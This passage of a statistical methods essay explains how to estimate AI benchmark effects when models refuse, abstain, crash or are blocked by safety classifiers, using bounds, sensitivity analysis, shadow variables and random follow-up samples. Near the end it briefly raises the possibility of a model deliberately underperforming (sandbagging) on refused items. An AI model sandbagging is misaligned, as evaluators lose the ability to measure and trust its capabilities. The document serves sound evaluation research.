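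The real data cover 8,450 Norwegian eighth-graders diagnosed with ADHD. The outcome is their score on a national numeracy test, and the score from fifth grade is missing for 10% of them. Medication had a small effect, and the estimated NATE was slightly larger than the FATE. de Aguas and colleagues suggest that practice at taking tests and medication may partly substitute for each other, which would make medication slightly more helpful to children without the practice. They add that hidden factors could also explain the gap. Because the treatment wasn't randomized, such factors could have distorted either estimate too.

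With so few scores missing, the two effects were bound to be close. The general relationship is:

NATE − FATE = share missing × (effect on those cases without the earlier result − effect on them with it)

Suppose medication helped the children who missed the first test 10 points more than it would have helped them if they had taken that test. The NATE would then exceed the FATE by only 1 point. In the two-pass benchmark, the share missing is 40% and the difference in brackets is −5 − 11 = −16, so the NATE is 6.4 points lower than the FATE.

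### Tasks with many steps

If a block comes partway through a run, as many did in LatchBio's tests, an agent may skip the blocked step and continue without a result that later steps would normally use. The full-answer effect for such a task is the difference the treatment would make if every step's R were set to 1, as in the FATE. A task with ten steps, any of which may lose its result, has up to 1,024 patterns of missing results. De Aguas and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models to fit grows this quickly, and that deciding which patterns should share information becomes hard.

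The problem is much smaller if a block ends the run. A ten-step task then has only eleven patterns, one for each number of completed steps. Medical researchers know this as monotone dropout, because a patient who leaves a trial misses all later visits. Mathur and colleagues use it to show that data can be MAR even when an ordinary m-graph suggests otherwise. Under some technical conditions, they prove that MAR holds exactly when two things are true of each incomplete variable:

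- No open path connects it with its own R, given the other variables.
- Any open path from it to another variable's R stops working when the variable is missing.

Suppose an agent runs a two-step task 1,000 times, and a classifier blocks step 1 in 200 randomly chosen runs, ending those runs. Step 1 succeeds in 400 of the other 800. The classifier then blocks step 2 in half of the runs where step 1 succeeded and in none of the runs where it failed. Without a block, step 2 would succeed 80% of the time after step 1 succeeds and 20% after it fails.

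The data are MAR, even though they appear to violate it in an ordinary m-graph, where the result of step 1 affects whether step 2 is missing and is itself missing in some runs. When step 1 is missing, step 2 is always missing too, whatever the result of step 1 would have been. The arrow from step 1's result to step 2's R is therefore inactive in exactly the runs where that result is missing. Step 2 succeeds in 240 of the 600 runs that reach it (40%). Weighting step 2's success rates by the recorded results of step 1 gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, the true figure for uninterrupted runs.

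Refusals of the final answer need separate treatment. In de Aguas and colleagues' main example and the estimator they derive from it, the missing value is a background variable and the final outcome is always recorded. If the system in the two-pass benchmark could also refuse the second pass, the evaluator would again have to choose between S and Y. The evaluator could estimate the scaffold's effect on S by using the formulas above with S in place of Y. To estimate its effect on Y, the evaluator could divide the correction by both the chance of a final answer and the chance of the assignment the item received, as Bia and colleagues did for missing wages. Final refusals would then have to be unrelated to correctness among items with the same features, first-pass record and assignment.

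## What can be concluded when a model abstains where it would be wrong?

In Case B of the worked example, the trained system answers 100 of the 400 biology items and tends to answer the ones it can solve. Topic adjustment and doubly robust estimation both give an apparent gain of 15 points, but the true gain is 7. An evaluator cannot calculate the true gain from the results file alone, but can work out a range that must contain it and narrow that range by making assumptions about the refused items.

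### Why more data wouldn't help

The trained system's biology results are 80 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 300 refusals. Let k be the number of refused items that it would have got right. Every k from 0 to 300 fits these results:

1. The system would get 80 + k of the 400 items right and 320 − k wrong.
2. Suppose it answers an item it would get right with probability 80 / (80 + k), and an item it would get wrong with probability 20 / (320 − k). Neither number can exceed 1.
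3. On average it then gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and refuses 300 items, whatever the value of k.

The two models compared earlier, with effects of +7 and +3 points, correspond to k = 160 and k = 120. At k = 90 the trained system would be no better than the untrained one, whose true accuracy is 68%, and at k = 210 it would be 12 points better. A larger benchmark would not rule out any of these possibilities.

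### Errors or low confidence?

The arrow from Y to R in the graph for Case B means that being wrong causes the refusal. Since a model has no access to the answer key, a more plausible graph is Y ← knowledge → confidence → R, where what the model knows about an item affects both its answer and its confidence, and low confidence leads it to abstain. By Mohan and Pearl's theorem, neither version is recoverable, because Y and R are neighbours in both, joined by an arrow in the first and by a hidden common cause in the second.

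The two versions differ in what would help. Suppose the system's confidence on the biology items was as follows:

| Confidence | Items | Would get right | Answered | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 144 (90%) | 80 | 72 |
| Low | 240 | 96 (40%) | 20 | 8 |

The totals are the same as in Case B. If the evaluator had a record of the model's confidence on all 400 items, they could use it as another feature, and the usual formula would give 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60%, the true accuracy. The record would have to cover the refused items and capture whatever drives the refusals. The number a model gives when asked how sure it is may not capture this.

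### How closely do abstentions track errors?

Some abstentions clearly follow the difficulty of the item, as when GPT-5 mini left JMed48k's image questions blank once the images were gone.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told each model that it should answer only if it was confident and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. The shares below come from their published rates, with some rounding.

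| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get fully right, so it abstained on only a small part of what it didn't know, despite the instruction. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figure was only 26%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

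Jackson and colleagues call this percentage the hallucination rate. It counts every abstention as a question the model couldn't have answered correctly, but an evaluator can't see whether that is true. If Haiku had answered everything, it might have got anywhere from 16% to about 78% right. The study is good evidence that models often give wrong answers instead of abstaining, but it can't show how often they would have been wrong on the questions they declined to answer.

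How often a model abstains also depends on what its developers reward. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that most benchmarks encourage confident errors by rewarding guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), so answering is better than abstaining when p is above c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. With a penalty of 1 point the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points it is 75%.

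Jackson and colleagues deduct 1 point for each wrong answer. Their Omniscience Index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

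The index gives every question a score, so it is a kind of as-deployed score and has no missing data. But it can rise without any gain in knowledge. A system that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly scores −20. If training teaches it only to abstain on 30 of those 60, its score rises to +10.

If a model's confidence matches its accuracy and it abstains only when that confidence is below 50%, it would get fewer than half of its refused items right. This inference isn't valid without both conditions. In Case B, it would cap the trained system's accuracy at 74%, but the true accuracy is 75% because the system would have got 53% of the refused items right.

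### Worst-case bounds

The safest approach, which the economist Charles Manski developed, makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. The evaluator computes accuracy twice, once as if every refused item would have been wrong and once as if every one would have been right. In Case B:

- A = 0: between 660 / 1,000 = 66% and 700 / 1,000 = 70%
- A = 1: between 590 / 1,000 = 59% and 890 / 1,000 = 89%

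The smallest possible effect is 59 − 70 = −11 points and the largest is 89 − 66 = +23. The range is 34 points wide, which is the sum of the refusal rates at A = 1 (30%) and A = 0 (4%).

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same kind of bounds by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity under linear constraints. It also shows that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow them without further information or assumptions. To bound the average effect over a larger population of items, an evaluator would have to widen the range to allow for sampling error.

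The bounds are more useful when the refusal rate is lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 23 of 267 tasks, its own accuracy lies between 79.0% and 87.6%. On SRE Bench, where it completed only 67 of 262 tasks alone, the bounds are 10.7% and 85.1%, a range from which a buyer could learn very little.

Bellibatlu and colleagues published bounds of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. Because of its refusals, they could only say that somewhere between 48.6% and 74.6% of the time, it gave the same verdict under two wordings. They preferred this range to a single number based on an assumption that nobody could check.

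### Assumptions that narrow the range

Weak assumptions can narrow the range of possible scores. If a model tends to abstain where it would be wrong, its accuracy on refused items should be no higher than its accuracy on answered items on the same topic. If the benchmark is multiple choice with four options, the model would probably get at least 25% of the refused items right by guessing. The table adds these assumptions one at a time for Case B.

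| Assumption about refused items | A = 0 | A = 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% to 70% | 59% to 89% | −11 to +23 |
| No more accurate than answered items on the topic | 66% to 68% | 59% to 83% | −9 to +17 |
| Also at least 25% right | 67% to 68% | 66.5% to 83% | −1.5 to +16 |
| Exactly as accurate as answered items on the topic | 68% | 83% | +15 |

The first three ranges contain the true effect of 7 points. The last row uses the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption, which gives a single, incorrect number. The guessing assumption raises the lower end the most, but it could fail on questions written to make a wrong answer more attractive than the right one.

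In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), David Lee studied the effect of Job Corps on wages, as Bia and colleagues did later. He made another assumption, monotonicity, which here means that training could change employment in only one direction. The arm with more recorded wages then contains people who would have a job either way, plus a known share who have a job only because of the arm they were in. Removing that share from the top or the bottom of that arm's wage distribution gives bounds on the effect for people who would have a job either way.

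The same calculation works in Case B if training only adds refusals. The untrained system answered 360 biology items, 180 of them correctly, and the trained system also answered 100 of the 360. Those 100 could all be among the untrained system's right answers or all among its wrong ones, so its accuracy on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The trained system's accuracy on them is 80%, so the effect of training on these items is between −20 and +80 points. With the 5-point gain on the 600 general items included, the effect on all 700 shared items is between +1.4 and +15.7 points.

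An evaluator with item-level results from both arms can count the shared items directly and doesn't need Lee's bounds. If the untrained system got 65 of the 100 shared biology items right, the effect on the 700 is 6.4 points. The bounds are useful when a developer publishes only totals, or when the budget allows each item to run in only one arm. They don't apply if the treatment removes some refusals and adds others, as a change of scaffold easily might. They also don't cover the 300 biology items that the trained system refused.

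### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

A sensitivity analysis of Case B can start from the MAR estimate of 15 points. Let δ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on refused items falls short of accuracy on answered items with the same topic and arm. If the untrained system's 40 refusals are random, then in Case B:

effect = 15 − 0.3 × δ

The factor 0.3 is the share of the benchmark that the trained system refused.

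| δ for the trained system | Accuracy on its refused items | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +15 |
| 27 | 53% | +7 |
| 50 | 30% | 0 |
| 80 | 0% | −9 |

The effect changes sign at δ = 50. If the same shortfall applied to the untrained system's refused items, the sign would change at about 57.

Judging whether a 50-point shortfall is large requires evidence from outside the formula, such as the untrained system's results. In the earlier test, the untrained system's accuracy was 21 points lower on the biology items that the trained system refused than on those the trained system answered. A shortfall of 50 would be more than twice that, so an evaluator could reasonably conclude that training helped, but would still be unsure whether it helped by 2 points or 12.

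An evaluator can also express the same departure as a ratio. At δ = 50, the trained system would have to be 5.4 times as likely to answer an item it would get right as one it would get wrong. In Case B the true ratio is 2.7.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) sets a limit on this kind of ratio for a German bank, which learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Applicants who would repay were allowed to be up to 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as those who wouldn't, given the same recorded features. The usual analysis of accepted customers had found nine features significant. Five of them kept the direction of their effect throughout the estimated range, but only one did after allowing for sampling error. The choice of limit is a matter of judgment. In Case B, a limit of 1.65 would put the effect at 11.3 points or more, which excludes the true effect.

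### When a doubly robust estimate is too optimistic

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested a doubly robust estimate in a setting where they could check the result. They used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate the model's performance on altered versions of the problems. One set of alterations changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. The estimate was too optimistic for both sets, more so for the second.

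The altered problems are comparable to refused items because the estimate relied on results from problems that differed in ways the recorded features didn't capture. The comparison is inexact because GPT-4.1 had probably seen the original problems in training, which would make them easier for a reason that doesn't apply to most refusals.

Lin and colleagues also give a limit on the error:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

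The data provide σ, the typical error of the outcome model, and ν, which grows with the size of the weights. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much these variables would improve the predictions, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two changes coincide. As Lin and colleagues raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, their worst-case estimate eventually reached GPT-4.1's true performance.

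Nobody can measure the strength of an unknown variable, so Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a known one and seeing how much the estimate changes. In Case B, this check can make an evaluator underestimate the error. Leaving out topic raises the trained system's estimated accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 83% to 84.3%. The 83% estimate is already 8 points too high, because the system's choice of items within biology matters far more than topic does. An evaluator who assumed that the unrecorded feature was about as strong as topic would miss most of this error.

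### Shadow variables

A different approach uses a shadow variable, which must meet two requirements. It must be related to the outcome (relevance), and once the outcome and other recorded features are given, it must be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing (exclusion). In Mohan and Pearl's example of unreported incomes, the shadow variable is work experience.

To see how the recovery works, suppose 80% of people who report a high income are experienced, compared with 40% of those who report a low income. Because reporting depends only on income, these percentages also hold for people who don't report. If 60% of the whole population is experienced, the share h with a high income must satisfy:

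0.8 × h + 0.4 × (1 − h) = 0.6

The solution is h = 50%. Mohan and Pearl write the equations as a matrix and invert it, which is possible as long as the two percentages differ.

Another model's score on the same item seems a natural shadow variable for a benchmark. Suppose another model answers all 400 biology items in Case B. It gets 60 right of the 80 that the trained system got right (75%), 5 of the 20 that the trained system got wrong (25%), and 220 of all 400 (55%). If h is now the trained system's accuracy on biology, the equation is 0.75 × h + 0.25 × (1 − h) = 0.55, which gives the correct value, h = 60%.

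This works because the example assumes that refusal depends only on whether the trained system would be right. Suppose instead that refusal depends on confidence, with the numbers in the confidence table above. The other model correctly answers 75% of the items on which the trained system is confident and 25% of the rest, because the same items are hard for both models.

| What refusal depends on | Other model's accuracy where the trained system was right | Where it was wrong | On all 400 items | Estimate for the trained system |
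|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75% | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| Confidence | 70% | 45% | 45% | 0% |

The true accuracy is 60% in both rows, but exclusion fails in the second. Among items the trained system would get right, it is more likely to answer those the other model also gets right, because it tends to be confident about them.

The trained system has already given 80 right answers, so the evaluator would know that an estimate of 0% is wrong. A milder failure would produce a wrong estimate that looked reasonable. Adding more models wouldn't necessarily expose the error. In this example, any model whose results are linked to the trained system's only through that confidence gives the same 0%, so several such models would agree.

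Bücker proves a general version of this problem. If a lender selects applicants with a score designed to predict repayment, a feature that improves the score can't satisfy exclusion, because the lender uses it to decide. An earlier analysis of the German bank's data, which Bücker coauthored, used months at the current address as the shadow variable. This feature was almost unrelated to the bank's decisions, but also to repayment. None of the 13 recorded features met both requirements. Of the six features Bücker examined in data from the US company Lending Club, the credit score predicted repayment best, but it affected the lending decision about five times as strongly.

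A model that abstains when it expects to be wrong resembles a lender that rejects applicants it expects to default. Bücker points out that a valid shadow variable could still exist if it predicted the outcome in a way that the lender's score couldn't use. On a benchmark, such a variable might be a common misconception that makes a model wrong without making it less confident. But Bücker's argument assumes that the features behind the score are recorded, and a model's confidence usually isn't. Correctness would then be a collider between confidence and the misconception, so comparing items that are equally right or wrong would link the misconception to refusal.

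A valid shadow variable can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose the other model gets 60% of the items that the trained system would get right and 50% of the rest, and so 56% overall. If, among the answered items, it gets 48 of the 80 that the trained system got right and 10 of the 20 that the trained system got wrong, the estimate is again 60%. If it had got 11 of those 20, with the same overall total, the estimate would be 20%. In Bücker's simulations with 500 cases, the data gave both an upper and a lower limit on how strongly missingness depended on the outcome in 53% of runs when the relevant correlation was 0.5, and in 2% when it was 0.05.

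For a valid shadow variable, *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the full distribution, and *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) compares doubly robust estimators. Double robustness doesn't protect these estimators if the exclusion restriction fails.

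### Weak shadow variables

Chen and colleagues keep the exclusion requirement but don't require the variable to be informative enough to give a single answer. They call such a variable a weak shadow variable, and it narrows the worst-case bounds by an amount that depends on how informative it is. Several AI models can supply these variables at once, and if all are valid, the combined bounds are never wider than those from any one variable.

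A test of the method used 3,300 customer service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which people had rated from 1 to 5. Language models were used to simulate customers and determine which ratings would be missing, and other language model prompts were used to assess the conversations. The average width of the bounds fell by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the bounds was off by 0.06 points on average, and its error was about 41% lower than that of older methods for data missing not at random (MNAR).

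Because every true rating was available, Chen and colleagues could check exclusion directly. Among conversations with the same true rating, the chance that the customer left a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points across the AI assessments. The best prompts asked for a neutral auditor's judgment on a factual question, such as whether the conversation had resolved the customer's problem. Prompts that described the customer's personality were more likely to pick up traits that affect whether someone leaves a rating.

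The result is encouraging for missing ratings, but it comes from simulated customers and concerns whether people report an experience they have already had. Abstention instead determines whether a model attempts an item at all, and the item's difficulty can affect both the abstention and the other model's score.

For items scored right or wrong, a shadow variable with any relevance, however weak, gives a single estimate. The more useful part of Chen and colleagues' method is then their sensitivity analysis, which allows limited violations of exclusion. In the version of Case B where the other model's score gave the correct 60%, suppose that the odds of a refusal may differ from their average by a factor of up to 1.5 depending on the other model's result, both among items the trained system would get right and among items it would get wrong. The trained system would then have got between 93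 and 229 of the 300 refused items right. Against an untrained accuracy of 68%, the effect is between +0.3 and +13.9 points.

This range is less than half as wide as the worst-case range, and it excludes a loss. But the limit of 1.5 on the factor is another judgment, and it would be too strict in the version where refusal depends on confidence, because the true factor there is 1.75.

### Omitted answers in human tests

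Designers of school tests have faced a similar problem for decades, because students skip questions. *Modelling non-ignorable missing-data mechanisms with item response theory models* (Holman and Glas, 2005) describes each student by two hidden traits. Ability affects whether an answer is right, and a general tendency to answer affects whether the student answers at all. The two traits may be correlated, so if weaker students skip more questions, the model uses the number skipped as evidence about ability.

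The model assumes that, given both traits and the question's properties, whether a student skips a question is unrelated to whether they would have got it right. Psychometricians call this latent ignorability. It allows for cautious students, but not for students who skip exactly the questions they can't solve.

Robitzsch (2021) criticizes Holman and Glas's assumption, latent ignorability, in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. He favors the more general Mislevy-Wu model, in which skipping a question can also depend on whether the answer would have been right. Latent ignorability and marking every skipped question wrong are both special cases of this model. In mathematics results from PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds, marking skipped questions wrong fitted the data better than latent ignorability for most countries. Skipping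 depended more on whether the answer would have been right when students had to write their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions.

Holman and Glas's model, applied to a benchmark, would treat each AI system as a student. It needs many systems because the relationship between ability and the tendency to answer can't be estimated from two arms. With results from enough other systems, it could correct for a system refusing questions that are hard for everyone. It would still miss the problem in Case B if the trained system can identify which questions it can solve for reasons that don't apply to the others. The Mislevy–Wu model allows for that, but its estimates depend on assumptions about how ability and difficulty produce right answers, and those assumptions need checking too.

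Robitzsch also argues that a good statistical fit shouldn't decide how a test is scored. He is concerned that a country's students could raise its average by skipping hard questions, which is the same concern behind JMed48k's fixed denominator.

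## Which extra runs would recover the refused answers?

For Case B, every method so far requires assumptions about the 300 biology items that the trained system refused. Answers to even some of those items would make most of the assumptions unnecessary. In double sampling, the evaluator runs the whole benchmark once, draws a random sample of the refused items, and gets answers to those by a route the developer has authorized. Survey organizations do the same when they mail a questionnaire and then send interviewers to a random selection of the households that didn't reply.

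### The follow-up calculation

Suppose the evaluator follows up 75 of the 300 refused items and 40 of the answers are right. Each refused item had a one-in-four chance of selection, so each answer counts four times, and the 40 right answers stand for 160. The trained system also got 510 general items and 80 biology items right the first time, so its estimated accuracy is:

(510 + 80 + 160) / 1,000 = 75%

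The untrained system refused only 40 items, few enough to follow up in full. If 20 of those answers are right, its accuracy is:

(480 + 180 + 20) / 1,000 = 68%

The difference is the true effect of 7 points. Topic adjustment and doubly robust estimation both gave 15.

This is the same kind of weighting that evaluators can use on the original answers, except that here the evaluator sets the probability of selection and so knows it exactly, instead of estimating it from the pattern of refusals.

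The uncertainty comes from the 225 refused items that nobody followed up. The trained system answered 53% of the sampled items correctly, with a standard error of about 5 points. Refused items make up 30% of the benchmark, so the standard error of the trained system's accuracy is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. The untrained system adds no uncertainty because the evaluator followed up all of its refusals. The table shows the precision for different follow-up sizes, assuming each sample gives the same estimate.

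| Refused items followed up | Standard error of the effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.6 points | +1.9 to +12.1 |
| 75 | 1.5 points | +4.1 to +9.9 |
| 150 | 0.9 points | +5.3 to +8.7 |
| 300 | 0 | +7 |

Without any follow-up, the worst-case range was −11 to +23, so even 30 extra answers are very informative. These figures are for this fixed set of 1,000 items. For a larger population of similar questions, the choice of items adds uncertainty. Including this uncertainty, the standard error with 75 follow-ups would be about 1.7 points if training never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and about 2.5 points if the two systems' results were unrelated.

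The follow-up also replaces the shortfall assumed in the sensitivity analysis with a measured one. Accuracy is 80% on the biology items that the trained system answered and about 53% on those it refused, a shortfall of 27 points.

If another model has answered all 300 refused items, the evaluator can make the estimate more precise by predicting each answer from that model's results and using the 75 follow-ups to correct the predictions, as in the augmented estimator. Predictions that explain half the variation would cut the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.1. Poor predictions would do little harm, because the selection probability is known to be right.

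Double sampling works even for a topic the system always refuses, where adjusting the original answers could not help. For Fable 5 on RareBench, getting answers to a random 100 of the 1,116 unscored cases would bring the standard error below 5 points.

### Why the sample must be random

The weight of four is justified only if the 75 items are a fair sample of the 300. Suppose the evaluator instead picks the 75 that look least alarming, and the system gets 55 of them right. Multiplying by four gives 220 right answers, an accuracy of 81% and an effect of +13 points, which is almost as wrong as the estimate without a follow-up. A random draw prevents this because nothing about an item, including whether the system would get it right, can affect its selection.

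Rerunning refused items until the system answers is not a substitute, because the answers may be a biased sample. The items that eventually get an answer may be the ones a classifier only narrowly blocks, or the ones on which the model is most confident. Even for a single item, the runs that get through may differ from the runs that don't.

Some items in the follow-up may be refused again. Suppose 15 of the 75 are, and 34 of the other 60 answers are right. Dropping the 15 would give 34 / 60 × 300 = 170 right answers and an effect of +8 points, but this assumes that the second refusals were unrelated to correctness. Replacing the 15 with other refused items would rely on the same assumption less visibly. Without that assumption, between 34 and 49 of the 75 would be right, which puts the effect between +4.6 and +10.6 points before allowing for sampling error. That range is 6 points wide because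 20% of the follow-up is missing and the refused items make up 30% of the benchmark.

An evaluator who has a second authorized route can try it on those 15 items. It often makes sense to group the refused items by cause first and draw a random sample from each group, since a classifier block and an abstention need different follow-up.

### Rerunning technical failures

Crashes can matter as much as refusals, and they are the easiest gaps to fill because the evaluator can rerun the same system unchanged. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent uses office software, online shops and other applications. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on Toolathlon's public leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.6% on the leaderboard and 74.7% in the system card. Anthropic attributes the differences to runs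 in which the leaderboard's software recorded no work, 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8 and 8 of 324 for Sonnet 5. The leaderboard counts these runs as failures.

### The same model with fewer safeguards

The best way to recover answers that a classifier blocked is to rerun those items on the same model with that classifier relaxed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are such a pair, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, but Mythos 5.1 is open only to organizations in Anthropic's trusted access programs.

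Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and GPU performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, both in Claude Code at maximum thinking effort. The two share the same weights, so the gap can't come from a difference in underlying ability. In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also reports this explanation.

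Chance may account for some of the gap. Mythos 5.1's score comes from 660 trials and Fable 5.1's from 990, and each has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 10 points. If none of the gap is due to chance, safeguards intervened in at least 5.1% of Fable 5.1's trials, or about 50, because each intervention can remove at most one pass.

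Anthropic gives version 5 scores of 42% for Fable and 45% for Mythos on the same benchmark. From version 5 to 5.1, Fable's as-deployed score rose 14 points, from 42% to 56%. Mythos, where the safeguards interfere less, rose 16 points, from 45% to 61%. The safeguards may therefore have hidden about 2 points of the improvement, though a difference that small could easily be noise. In The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, the launch table for version 5 similarly has asterisks on scores where fallbacks put Fable 5 slightly below Mythos 5.

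An evaluator with access to Mythos could make the same comparison for version 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model for both, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

The first of this route's two practical limits is access. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outside evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. An evaluator in that position could draw the random sample and ask the developer to run it. The evaluator would still decide which items count, and would have to share 75 private test items instead of 300.

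The second limit is that a permissive configuration may still refuse. At the launch of version 5, Anthropic planned a biology program that would remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards but leave its cybersecurity safeguards in place. A benchmark that mixes biology and cybersecurity questions would still have gaps. Relaxing a classifier also doesn't stop the model itself from declining. Anthropic notes in the system card, as quoted by paddo, that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 alone would have refused.

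Developers can sometimes also run a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. But Anthropic describes this as a separate version that exists during training, so its answers are weaker evidence about the released model than answers from a configuration with identical weights.

### Asking for a guess

Relaxing a classifier won't recover abstentions, because the model itself left the item blank. Instead, the evaluator can rerun the item with an instruction to give a best answer even when unsure. In Case B, if the trained system abstained on all 300 refused items, the evaluator could do this for the 75 in the sample. On a short factual quiz, following up every abstention would be practical. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, for example, forced guesses would have narrowed the wide range for Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy to a single figure.

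Forced guesses would also help interpret Xun and colleagues' image-removal test. If GPT-5 mini would have correctly guessed a quarter of the 20.3% of questions it left blank, counting the blanks as errors makes the images look about 5 points more useful than they were.

With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so some forced guesses will be right by luck. If the trained system got 53% of its forced guesses right, it may have been able to answer only 38% of those items without guessing, and got a quarter of the rest by luck (38 + 0.25 × 62 = 53.5). These lucky guesses belong in the follow-up score because Y counts any right answer, and the system's original answers include some luck too. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge alone has to correct every item in both arms for guessing, because correcting only the follow-up would penalize the system that abstains more.

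The instruction may also change how the model works on the question. A model told that any answer will do might stop reasoning early and score lower than it would in a serious attempt. It might also try harder than it did in the run where it abstained.

Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to reference material, its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. This suggests that a model would get some of the questions it abstains on right and others wrong, which is a reason to doubt the rule that scores every abstention as an item the model couldn't have solved. The evidence is weaker than a forced-guess experiment would provide, because the two models have different training.

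### Rewriting the item

If no authorized configuration will answer an item, the evaluator can write a harmless one that requires the same skill. For example, a task on how a virus adapts to its host might become one about zebrafish with the same file format, statistics and number of steps. The matched prompts in *RefusalBench* could serve as a template. The new item has to be harmless in substance, because disguising the original request would be an attempt to get around the safeguard, and no legitimate evaluation should depend on that.

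This is the weakest route because it measures accuracy on a different item. If the original was hard because it required knowledge of viruses, the zebrafish version leaves out the knowledge the benchmark was meant to test. Even changes to surface details can affect accuracy, as Lin and colleagues found with altered mathematics problems.

Rewritten items are more useful for testing a general skill, such as data analysis, than for testing knowledge of a refused topic. The evaluator can check how well they work by also rewriting some items the system answered and comparing its accuracy on both versions.

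### Would the tested system have given the same answer?

The follow-up estimate is correct only if the route gets as many refused items right as the tested system would have. As with a fallback, any gap shifts the estimate in proportion to the share of items refused. In Case B, the trained system refused 30% of items, so a route that scores 10 points too low on those items would lower the estimated effect by 3 points.

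At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. That is plausible for models with identical weights, but the follow-up depends on the two also performing the same on items where the safeguards intervened, which Anthropic's comparison didn't cover.

A difference in test conditions can look like an effect of safeguards. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about US Treasury documents, Databricks reported 57.9% for Fable 5, while Anthropic measured 67.1% for Mythos 5 with no safeguards. The 9-point gap may reflect the document format instead, because Databricks had the model read the documents as images, whereas Anthropic supplied extracted text. Anthropic notes that all models score substantially lower when they work from the raw files.

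Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports internal experiments in which infrastructure alone changed scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. Follow-up runs should therefore use the same scaffold, prompt, tools, time limits and computing resources as the original runs, apart from the one change that lets the system answer.

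An evaluator can partly test the match by sending answered items through the same route. In Case B, the trained system answered 100 biology items and got 80 right. If the route also gets about 80 right, the evaluator has found no sign of a mismatch. If it gets 70, the route may understate the system's accuracy by 10 points. If the same gap holds on the refused items, the system's accuracy on them would be 63% instead of 53%, and the effect would be 10 points instead of 7.

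Part of such a drop could come from chance. If the system tends to answer on runs that happen to go well, a second run on the same items would score lower even if the system hadn't changed. The evaluator should therefore also rerun the original configuration on the 100 items and compare the route's score with the score from that rerun.

Passing this test is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could behave differently on the refused items. It might answer a question about a pathogen more vaguely, even when permitted to answer, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. An evaluator can still check the follow-up transcripts for vague or unfinished answers.

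Even a perfect match recovers only the full-answer effect. Most users don't have access to Mythos 5.1, so its score should appear next to Fable 5.1's, not replace it.

### What to record

A follow-up is possible only if the evaluator knows which items went unanswered and why. For each item, arm and run, the results file should include:

- R, with a separate code for each cause: crash, unreadable answer, classifier block, refusal by the model, or abstention. The cause determines which route to use.
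- The stage at which the refusal came, with the transcript up to that point.
- The model version, the scaffold, and the date and version of the safeguards.
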